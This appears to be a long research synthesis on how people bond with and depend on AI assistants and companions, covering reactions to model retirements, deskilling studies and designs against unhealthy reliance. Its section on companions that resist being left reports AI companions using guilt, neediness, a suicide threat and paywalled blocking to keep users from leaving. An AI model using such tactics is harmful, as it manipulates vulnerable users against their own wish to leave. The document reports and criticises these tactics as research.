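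People often gave both practical and personal reasons. Of the posts about personalised support and collaborative history, 63% also mentioned trust or the relationship. Lai quotes a creative professional who called the model "my partner in my creative business", which could describe either a colleague or a very good tool. Complaints about rights appeared alone more often, and about a third of the posts that made them gave no other reason.

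Reactions differed greatly by language in *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025), a study of 150 posts from the first 48 hours, mostly on X. Attachment was the main subject of 78% of the Japanese posts (58 of 74) but only 38% of the English ones (29 of 76). More of the English posts were jokes, insults or criticism of OpenAI. Naito attributes the difference to Japanese culture encouraging people to define themselves through their relationships, whereas Western cultures encourage them to see themselves as independent.

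That may be part of the reason, but the study cannot establish it. Nobody knows how the people who posted in Japanese differed from those who posted in English in age, how they used ChatGPT, or why they were on X. The coding rules probably also widened the gap, because ambiguous posts went into the more emotional category and emotional tone was more often ambiguous in Japanese. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since Naito and the language model that did the second coding disagreed on only 27 posts, some of them in English. A safer conclusion is that English-language posts, which make up all of Lai's sample, may understate how often people elsewhere describe losing a companion.

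### What users said and did when questioned

For *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Jaime Banks of Syracuse University's iSchool asked 58 Soulmate users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most described the loss as a death, some metaphorically and some literally. Many had faced the closure together with their companion, and most saved the persona so that they could recreate it on another service. According to the iSchool, a few were merely disappointed, while others were deeply distraught.

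According to Lai's summary of the Soulmate study, how people coped depended on whether they saw the companion as a person, an idea, data, a platform or just a function. Somebody who thinks of a companion as an idea can take it elsewhere, unlike somebody who thinks it exists only in one app. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study of online communities of companion users, similarly found that how people understood an ending depended on whom they held responsible, how final they thought it was, and how human the companion seemed.

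Some Replika users did not blame the companion for rejecting them. PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children* describes people who saw their Replika as a fellow victim of the change, with no control over what it said. One recalled that "I needed to be here for her and I did". The sample was small and mostly male, but these users cared for their Replika even while it was rejecting them, and caring for the other party was the clearest sign of a companion in the comparison with prostheses.

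About a month after the July closures, Chinese journalists interviewed more than ten users for 凤凰网's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"). One was Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant and had told nobody about her companion, Ai Rui. Their last exchange was about dinner. She told him to wait for her to get home and got the reply that the character no longer existed. A month later she was still so distracted that she could cut her hand while chopping vegetables and not notice. If Ai Rui were still there, she would have sent him a photo of the wound and expected him to comfort her.

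Zhan Wei found out three days late that her AI companion was gone. One of her relatives had died, and she opened the app to talk to the companion after dealing with the arrangements. She was turning to it for comfort while grieving for a person, which is the kind of behaviour that Khan and Blagrove want researchers to look for. Her story is only an anecdote, told afterwards to a journalist.

Rebuilt companions satisfied some users more than others. A woman the article calls Yezi, who had modelled her companion on an ex-boyfriend, exported 35,000 messages and recreated the companion on another service within days. The new version had no sense of time and no longer seemed to have a life of his own, but she was happy that he still existed. Xiaojing had talked to her companion for 673 days. She could not transfer any of the conversations because somebody else had created the character, and the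 version she rebuilt gave rambling, disconnected replies. Others refused to try because they believed that even with the same data and memories he would not be the same.

Sixth Tone interviewed a woman surnamed Chen who had also based a companion on an ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She tried the sister app and paid for a replacement elsewhere, but it never felt the same. She may well be the same person as Yezi, in which case the two articles describe a single case and her early relief did not last.

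### Testing the three bonds

Users with an interpersonal attachment to an assistant should write about losing someone, while users who depend on it functionally should write about lost work. Users who have incorporated it into their sense of self should write about missing a part of themselves or doubting their own abilities. Users with any of these bonds, or none, may complain of unfair treatment.

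The table compares the three studies that counted what GPT-4o users wrote. Each figure comes from the closest matching category in its study, so figures in a row are easier to compare than figures in a column. For Lai, "lost work" is the productivity code, and "unfair treatment" covers words about rights, choice or consent. For Naito, "lost work" is the category for effects on habits and daily life, and "unfair treatment" is the category for criticism of how OpenAI runs its platform.

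| Posts | Losing someone, or a relationship | Losing a way of working | Unfair treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai, all 1,482 posts | 27% | 4% | 16% |
| Wu, 22,879 posts giving a reason | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Naito, 76 English posts | 38% | 7% | 8% |
| Naito, 74 Japanese posts | 78% | 4% | 1% |

Interpersonal attachment ranks first in every row, but the first column covers more than talk of death. Wu's category includes people who simply trusted GPT-4o or felt safe with it, and none of the three studies separately counted how many described it as dead. Banks's study is still the best evidence that people commonly see such a loss as a death, but its participants had chosen an app designed for companionship.

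Functional dependence is uncommon, which is surprising because most people use ChatGPT for practical tasks. GPT-5 may have done those tasks well enough that people who relied on ChatGPT for them had little reason to join a campaign. The figures may also be too low, because some of the people who complained about GPT-5's style or the lack of an equivalent were probably talking about work.

Incorporation is almost absent from the counts. None of the studies had a category for losing part of oneself, so coders could not have recorded it directly, but two results suggest that they did not miss much. Only 1% of the reasons in Wu's study fell outside the main categories, so the categories probably did not overlook a common complaint. In Lai's study, only one of 1,482 posts received the code for people who relied on the model for decisions at the expense of their own judgement and felt anxious without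 it.

More than one person interviewed by 凤凰网 called their companion "another dimension of oneself". This is the closest statement in these accounts to Leggett's "it became me". But they were describing an ideal partner, and people say similar things about their husbands and wives. De Freitas and colleagues measured how close Replika users felt to their companions using a scale that psychologists designed for human relationships. It shows pairs of overlapping circles, one for the self and one for the other, and a large overlap means that two separate individuals are close.

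Words of grief can come from someone who has lost a part of themselves as well as from someone who has lost a companion, which is a problem for the test. Leggett also spoke of mourning her implant, and if she had posted that under a hashtag, a coder would almost certainly have classed it as relational loss. Stronger evidence for interpersonal attachment comes from details that would make no sense for a body part, such as Replika users standing by a companion they saw as a victim, or Soulmate users discussing the closure with theirs.

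Unfair treatment was a bigger theme than the table suggests. Lai's 16% comes from matching posts against a list of words. A similar list matched 72 posts explicitly complaining that OpenAI had removed people's choice, but Lai's reported accuracy figures imply that human readers found about 340, or 23% of the total. That is not far short of the share expressing attachment. In Wu's study, the most common demand was for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, which appeared in 46% of posts that made a demand. Requests to keep the model or have it back appeared in 42%, and requests for compensation in only 1%.

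Lai argues that being forced to switch turned private grievances into a protest about rights. Among the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. They were no more likely than other posts to use the language of grief and friendship. The link with rights is partly due to how the posts were classified, because the list of rights words included "choice" and "consent", which people are likely to use when they complain of being forced. Still, the absence of any link with grief suggests that the two complaints are separate. Giving users more say might therefore reduce complaints about rights without reducing grief over a lost companion.

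Talk about rights can also hide users' feelings. After the Chinese closures, many campaigners insisted that they were not emotionally dependent on their companions and were defending their digital intellectual property. The journalists who interviewed them thought they said this partly as a tactic and partly out of shame, after friends and relatives had reacted with contempt. One woman's mother thought she was delusional. Admitting dependence would also have weakened the campaigners' case under rules against emotional dependence. English-speaking users of GPT-4o may have had the opposite incentive, because a public plea for a dying friend attracts more sympathy than a complaint about software.

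These samples all consist of people who chose to speak. De Freitas expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person, and the same is probably true of the #keep4o posters in Wu's data, who averaged ten posts each. The counts can show what the campaigners cared about, but not how many of GPT-4o's users grieved or what proportion of all users has each kind of bond. A person like Owen, who spends an irritating week adjusting his instructions and then forgets about it, would hardly appear in these samples.

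### How long the distress lasts

None of the studies of posts followed individual users, so they provide little evidence about recovery. In the 2024 Replika study, the share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level for nearly a month, apart from one day. The data end on 28 February, 26 days after the update began, so the distress may have lasted longer. Posting about GPT-4o peaked around the model's retirement in February 2026, stayed high for a while and then declined. Some of those people had presumably recovered, but others may have given up on changing OpenAI's mind, moved to another service or left X.

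The best study that followed the same people over time was *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which people gave up AI voluntarily. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them 40 dollars a week to stop. They randomly assigned 306 people to two weeks without AI assistants and 319 to one day without them, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this. Everyone answered repeated surveys during the two weeks, and 442 answered another survey two weeks later.

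Losing ChatGPT for two weeks made people slightly less lonely. Compared with the one-day group, their loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations during the trial and was 0.16 lower at the follow-up. They saw more people in person and felt better supported. Some said they asked friends or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. The researchers found no significant effect on their emotional state or on how long they worked. People with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more, the opposite of what one would expect if long use generally made people suffer without it.

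The trial has little bearing on someone like Carol, however. People who dreaded two weeks without their companion were unlikely to volunteer, and 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. About a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Participants also knew when they would get the same assistant back, whereas Zhan Wei had no such assurance. The follow-up is also weaker than the main result, because 76% of the two-week group answered it but only 66% of the one-day group did.

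It is more useful for judging people like Owen. If many ordinary users had incorporated their assistant, taking it away should have left them feeling less capable. Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in how competent the two groups felt at the end of the two weeks. At the follow-up, when everyone could use AI again, the two-week group felt more competent than the other by 0.18 standard deviations, perhaps because they had discovered that they could manage without it. These are self-ratings, though, and someone can feel competent while doing a task less well than before.

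## Measuring what users can still do without the assistant

To find out whether people can still do a task without an assistant, researchers need to test their performance before they get the assistant (A), while they use it (B), and after it is removed (C). The gain from the assistant is B minus A, and the lasting loss in unaided performance is A minus C.

Suppose a translator scores 60 out of 100 before using an assistant, 80 with it, and 60 again after losing it. The 20-point drop shows only that the assistant helped, because she still translates as well on her own as she did before. If she scored 50 after losing it, the lasting loss would be 10 points.

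People can depend heavily on an assistant without having lost any ability by using it. Hamid, the invented stroke survivor, might score 20 before he has his assistant (A), 80 with it (B) and 20 after losing it (C). Taking it away would do him a great deal of harm, even though using it has done him none. B minus C estimates how much ability a user would lose without the assistant, and A minus C estimates how much they have already lost by using it.

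A minus C is misleading for learners, who would have improved anyway. If a student's unassisted score rises from 40 to 50 over a term with an assistant, A minus C is −10, which looks like a benefit. But if similar students without an assistant went from 40 to 60, the assistant has reduced the student's gain by 10 points. So studies of learners need a comparison group that starts at the same level, and the lasting loss is that group's final unassisted score minus the assisted group's. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) calls this failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling", as opposed to deskilling, which is losing a skill one already had.

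Most data on AI use cover only what people do with the assistant. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that companies' records of millions of conversations show what people asked for and what they got, but not what they could do alone before or afterwards.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. During the exam, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

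Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before with 648 they performed without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compares A with something close to C, though the doctors were still using the AI on other patients.

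Patients were not randomly divided between the two periods, so something else may have changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel or make clear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. However, the later group had fewer women (55% against 62%), and men are more likely to have adenomas, so this difference should have slightly raised the detection rate, which instead fell.

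Margondai and colleagues report another objection, weaker than it sounds, that the study's secondary measures did not significantly decline. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about a fifth was proportionally the same as in the main result, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. Only the count of advanced adenomas, which are rare, held steady.

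*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

| Doctors | A | B | C | Gain (B − A) | Apparent lasting cost (A − C) |
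|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 7.6 points | −4.4 points |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | −1.6 points | 1.1 points |

Only the gain of 7.6 points is statistically reliable. The −4.4 is mostly an effect of which of the less experienced doctors did the procedures, so it is weak evidence that they learned from the AI. The three of the seven with the lowest detection rates at the start each did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. If all seven had kept their original rates, the group's detection rate in the last phase would have been 35.8%.

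The trial does not refute the Polish study, because it included so few doctors that the results for the experienced group are still compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that both findings could be right, if unassisted detection suffers while doctors switch between working with and without AI and recovers once AI is no longer available. That would be a reason to measure C more than once. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence of benefit, with better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

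### Students and other learners

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports the most influential experiment on learners. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with no AI.

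KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on the test that followed. Students with the version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI.

The researchers assigned the tools at random, so the gap can't be explained by better or keener students choosing one of them. But the test covered material the students had only just met. They may have learned less of the new topic, which would be never-skilling, without losing any mathematics they already knew. The same caution applies to a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without it scored about 67%. This result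 is a warning for Owen, the invented programmer who counts a language he has never written unaided among his skills, but it doesn't show that he is forgetting languages he already knew.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on the effects of AI assistance within 15 minutes. Participants recruited online solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. Those with GPT-5 then lost access to it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

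In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the others. The comparison was unfair because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, and those with AI could pass by copying its answers. This removed 43 people from the comparison group but only six from the AI group. In the second experiment, with 667 people, Liu and colleagues based exclusions on an unassisted test at the start. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in how often people skipped a problem was no longer reliable. In the reading experiment, with 201 people, those who had used AI answered 76% of the questions correctly and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for the others.

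The gap more likely comes from missed practice, or from reluctance to make an effort after being given answers, than from people forgetting how to do fractions in 13 minutes. Pay did not depend on the number of correct answers, so giving up did not reduce it. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the AI, so they cannot say whether the effect would last until the next day.

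Two other trials from 2026 found no harm. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and write to their boss about it. AI improved the work by 1.24 standard deviations for less educated people and 0.83 for more educated ones. In a follow-up without AI immediately afterwards, less educated people who had used it did better than those who had not, by 0.17 standard deviations, while the more educated showed no reliable difference. Unlike participants in the fraction experiments, these people could earn more by doing well, which may partly explain the different result. But the follow-up was about the same problem, so some of the benefit may be memory of what the assistant wrote rather than skill.

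In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, and the advantage was still there a week later. Fan reports that the study had 211 participants and that the gains were concentrated among those who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment, where people who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and people who asked for hints solved 76%. Participants in both studies chose how to use the assistant, so perhaps the more motivated ones asked for explanations or hints.

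Lasting harm could also take longer to appear than most trials run. Fan describes an experiment by André Barcaui in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot and took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18%, but within six months their marks in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams, a fall of 18 to 24%, took about two years to emerge. Students were not assigned AI at random, and some may have turned to it because they were starting to struggle or lose interest, which would have lowered their marks anyway.

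### Outages and a ban

Outages remove an assistant from people who did not volunteer to give it up. Cruces and colleagues note that in a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, an AI system that suggested replies raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. *When AI performs, what remains?* reports that agents kept part of their gains when the system failed. After only a month of use, agents handled chats during an outage hardly faster than before they got the system, but after three months they were noticeably faster. The improvement appeared among those who had followed the suggestions closely.

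The result is encouraging but imprecise. Outages were rare, lasted from minutes to hours and did not affect everyone. Chats during outages may also have been easier than usual. The study measured how long these chats took, but not whether the agent solved the customer's problem.

Italy blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares programmers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain, using records of over 36,000 people on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. In the first two working days of the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy were about 10% more likely than expected to produce any work on the site. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs.

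The study of the ban cannot show whether using ChatGPT causes lasting harm, because it compares people just before and just after they lost access and has no data from before they started using it. It covers four working days, when people could get around the block or use other AI tools, including GitHub's own coding assistant. The result for beginners may simply mean that the ChatGPT of early 2023 slowed them down, and today's assistants are far better at programming.

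### What rehabilitation clinicians test

Rehabilitation clinicians have long measured a device's immediate help separately from its lasting effect on the user. For example, some people cannot lift the front of one foot after a stroke, so it drags. A stimulator on the leg can lift it with small electric pulses at each step. To test the stimulator, therapists time the person walking a short distance with it on and then off, at the first fitting and again some months later. They call the difference between on and off the orthotic effect, and the change over time in walking with it off the therapeutic effect. A lasting loss of unaided ability would be a negative therapeutic effect.

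After months of using the stimulator, some people walk faster than before even with it off, perhaps because they have been walking more. But people also recover from strokes without a stimulator, so therapists, like researchers who study learners, need a comparison group to tell how much of the improvement is due to the device.

Muscles immobilized by a plaster cast shrink within weeks. A brace that supports a joint but lets it move and bear weight keeps the muscles working more than a cast does. Therapists often prescribe exercises alongside the brace and have the patient wear it less during recovery. They can check for lost strength by measuring how hard the patient can push or pull with the brace off.

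Some people with hearing loss in both ears wear only one hearing aid. Over the years, the ear without an aid can get worse at understanding speech, even if it still detects tones as faint as before. Fitting a second aid sometimes restores part of the lost ability. Audiologists check for this decline by testing each ear separately, with and without an aid, using spoken words as well as tones.

Therapists test what a person with a leg prosthesis needs to do when it is off, such as getting from the bed to a chair at night. They don't judge the prosthesis by how well its user walks without it, even though it can preserve strength and balance by keeping the person walking. Similarly, an employer only needs to test people on the tasks they will sometimes have to do without the assistant.

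In all these examples, people keep an ability best when the device leaves them to do the part of the task that exercises it. This fits the difference between asking an assistant for hints and asking it for answers. Users of assistants probably lose ability at a different speed, since a muscle shrinking in a cast is a different process from a programmer forgetting a command. Some devices also help people gain an ability. Leggett learned from her implant to notice the early signs of a seizure, so in that respect she was better off after losing the implant than before she had it.

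### A protocol for a workplace or a school

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes introducing assistants that draft decisions to teams in random order and giving everyone regular tests with the tool switched off. For example, an insurer with 60 claims handlers could give the assistant to half the teams in January and the rest in July.

The test should cover work that people must do during an outage and work they need to master to catch the assistant's mistakes. Each handler might decide five past claims from scratch and check five draft decisions, some with planted errors. Markers would score accuracy and speed without knowing which group each handler is in. They would also count unfinished claims, since people may give up sooner as well as make more errors. Each round needs different claims of similar difficulty.

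| Month | Teams starting in January | Teams starting in July |
|---|---|---|
| November and December | A | A |
| February | B | Test without the assistant |
| March and June | C | Test without the assistant |
| December | B and C | B and C |

Testing A twice shows how much scores vary by chance and how much people improve just from taking the test. For C, the assistant is off only during the test, as in an outage.

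Suppose both groups average 70 at A. In June, the January teams score 66 without the assistant, and the July teams, who have not had it yet, score 72. The January teams have dropped 4 points from A to C, but they are 6 points below the July teams, so the estimated lasting loss is 6 points. If individual scores typically change by about 10 points between tests, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 5 points between two groups of 30, and somewhat more if members of a team tend to change together. A 6-point difference therefore justifies another test but does not prove a loss.

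The insurer should set its rule before it sees any scores. A reasonable rule would be to retest within a month if the lasting drop in scores exceeds 5 points, and to act if the second test confirms it. Any handler who falls below the minimum standard for decisions that could seriously harm a customer needs help at once, whatever the group average. The simplest remedy is regular practice, such as deciding one claim in ten without the assistant. Another is to change how the assistant helps. If scores recover after a few weeks of practice, the handlers were out of practice but had not lost the skill. If C stays steady but is far below B, the handlers have lost no skill, and the insurer needs a plan for outages instead of more training.

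Managers cannot judge how well people work without AI by looking at their assisted work or asking them how they are doing. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better at a game with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). After playing unaided, people who had received help earlier also rated their success higher than those who had never received any, though they had not reliably played better. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) likewise found that people scored higher on logic puzzles while using AI than they did later on their own.

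A school can use the same design with classes that start using the assistant in different terms. At the start of the year and every half-term, students would take a closed-book test on the material they have practised, with some questions on earlier topics to check retention. The school should continue for at least two years because the effect on Chinese entrance exams appeared slowly. It should act if, on two tests in a row, closed-book marks fall behind those of classes that have not started yet while homework marks rise. If closed-book marks fall equally in all classes, the more likely cause is a harder test or a change in teaching.

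## Designing an assistant against unhealthy reliance

A rehabilitation therapist who fits someone with a prosthetic leg wants them to wear it all day and rely on it, but also makes sure they have crutches or a wheelchair for the weeks when the stump is sore or the leg is being repaired. People usually depend on a device because it works, so dependence alone is not a sign of harm.

For some disabled people, an AI assistant is an assistive device. Blind people use the app Be My Eyes to have an AI model describe a letter, a food packet or the view from a window. Hamid, the invented stroke survivor, uses an AI assistant to write to his bank. A designer who tried to reduce everybody's dependence on AI would make these people's lives worse.

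Disability scholars argue more broadly that everyone depends on other people and on tools. Sighted people depend on street lamps, but nobody calls them dependent, because towns supply lighting as a matter of course. The disabled activists who built the independent living movement in the United States in the 1970s took independence to mean control over one's own life rather than doing everything unaided. On this view, a man who dresses in fifteen minutes with help and then goes to work is more independent than one who takes two hours to dress himself and is then too tired to go out.

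The argument is convincing, but it doesn't justify reliance on every assistant. The man can tell his helper how he wants things done and hire somebody else if he is unhappy. Users of an assistant have much less say over the company that runs it.

### Four tests

Unhealthy reliance is use that leaves a person with less ability, worse relationships or less control over their use than they would otherwise have. Loneliness in someone who uses a companion app is not enough to show unhealthy reliance, because they may have been lonely before they downloaded it and the app may have had no effect. The table presents the definition as questions and adds exposure to one provider's decisions.

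| Test | Question to ask | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | Can the person do less unaided than they otherwise could, at something they need to do unaided? | Needing help with a task they could never do |
| Displaced relationships | Do they see or confide in other people less than they otherwise would? | Having few friends |
| Loss of control over use | Do they carry on after deciding to stop or cut down? | Long hours |
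| Exposure to one provider | If the company changed or withdrew the assistant tonight, what would they do tomorrow? | Preferring one assistant |

Exposure is a risk more than a harm. A person can be exposed for ten years and never suffer for it. That might have been true of Rita Leggett if NeuroVista had found more investors. The table includes exposure because a company can end someone's use against their will, and a designer can address that risk in advance.

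Hamid passes the first three tests. He has lost no ability by using the assistant, he writes to his sister more than he could without it, and he stops using it when he has finished. But if only one service has a record of how he phrases things, he is very vulnerable to losing it and needs a backup.

Users can get real support from an AI companion and still be unable to stop using it when they want to. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes an interview with a 20-year-old autistic man whose AI companion claimed that it was autistic too and that its family had disliked it for that. He said the conversations helped his mental health and were worth the 40 dollars he paid. He had also decided to leave the app, Kindroid, but found that he couldn't, because the companions waved and moved their mouths when they talked.

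### What the trials found about loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large trial of how chatbots affect people's social lives. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

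In the month-long trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who used it less, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. The trial cannot show that ChatGPT makes people lonely, because participants chose how long to chat, and a bad month might have caused both the loneliness and the chatting. Average loneliness across the whole sample fell very slightly, as did time with other people, but there was no group that went without a chatbot, so either change could have been due to the season.

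The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are better evidence, and their results are rather surprising. For the same amount of daily use, people assigned either of the two voices were less emotionally dependent than people who typed. People given personal topics were a little lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. Among heavy users, being given impersonal topics was associated with more dependence. However, people given the engaging voice used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Because the voice affected how long people talked, comparing people with equal use partly undoes the random assignment.

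None of the participants used ChatGPT much. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, hardly more than the researchers required, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. After the first week, their average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. By contrast, Li, a 24-year-old student whom Sixth Tone interviewed after the Chinese closures, had talked to her companion for more than five hours a day.

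*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a later British experiment that changed the chatbot's behaviour directly. The researchers had found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship, through humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of caring about the user. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, and subtracting it made it colder. They created five versions of the model and assigned 2,028 adults to them at random. The participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

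The warmer versions made people sadder at the end of conversations, by 6 points out of 100, and more eager to have an AI companion in future, also by about 6 points. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, and the margin of error ruled out a benefit of more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation. People found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

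Attachment peaked at the moderately warm version, and the warmest one put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway to the setting that produced the most attachment.

Kirk and colleagues also counted people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. It appeared in 23% of participants, but some people would show the pattern by chance because both feelings fluctuate from week to week. The difference between groups is more informative. Roughly one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warmer version instead of a colder one. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was one for every 11.

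Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept their companions had lower wellbeing, apparently because they spent less time with people. The study adjusted for the 63% who dropped out, but it did not assign people to keep or leave their companions, and people whose friendships were already failing may have been more likely to keep them.

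Short-term relief from loneliness is better established. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting a companion every day helped less than texting a randomly chosen fellow participant, though the human pairs had met briefly first. Whether a companion leaves someone better off probably depends on what they would have done otherwise.

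AI can displace human contact even when users feel no affection for it, since the mostly practical users who gave up AI for two weeks in the 2026 trial became less lonely. When Zhao and colleagues asked them how their social lives had changed, 42% described an improvement and about as many noticed little difference. Only 8% mentioned asking people for help they would have sought from AI, so the use of ChatGPT in place of colleagues' help may explain only part of the effect.

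### Companions that resist being left

Some apps make it hard to stop using them. Chen and Hiniker's 16 interviewees had all been in a romantic relationship with an AI, mostly between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared extracts from their chats in a diary. One woman's companion asked her repeatedly every morning whether she really loved him. Another woman's companion told her that he would kill himself if she left. A third companion blocked his user whenever they argued, and the messages she sent to win him back used up her free allowance, so she had to pay for more.

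Chen and Hiniker call these relationship-based deceptive patterns, designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's urge to look after a relationship. The paywall fits that description well. The suicide threat is harder to classify, because it came from a character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a novel. A company that lets such a character threaten suicide is negligent, but it may not have planned the threat. The participants chose which parts of their chats to share, and the researchers found some of them through their posts about their experiences, so it is not possible to tell from the study how common any of this is.

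*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how often companion apps use emotional tactics to keep users from leaving. GPT-4o played a user on six apps, exchanging four messages and then saying goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, neediness, a teasing hint or a similar tactic, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which is marketed as a wellness companion, did so.

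An experiment then tested whether the tactics work. After 15 minutes with a chatbot, 1,161 people said goodbye and received one of six replies. They were free to leave at once.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Extra time, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 0.2 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you", with a plea to stay | 0.9 | 42 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 |
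| A complaint that the user had not answered | 1.5 | 55 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 |
| A hint that there was one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The hint worked by making people curious, and anger, not enjoyment, explained many of the extra messages in the other groups. In a sample of the people who replied, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, and one told the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

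The danger is that a companion chatbot may use these tactics every night on somebody who is already trying to cut down. Spending an extra minute or so with an unfamiliar chatbot is not unhealthy reliance. The companies may not gain much either, because in a further experiment the tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

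### Asking for an attempt and fading the help

Before offering a solution, an assistant can ask what the user has already tried. The closest test of this is the Turkish school trial, in which a tutor that gave hints avoided the harm that ready-made answers did to later test scores. The question would probably help someone learning to program, but it would not help someone fixing a payroll system at midnight, who would switch to an assistant that just answered. Hamid would find it insulting, since every sentence he sends already begins with his own attempt. The question therefore suits a learning mode that the user or their school turns on.

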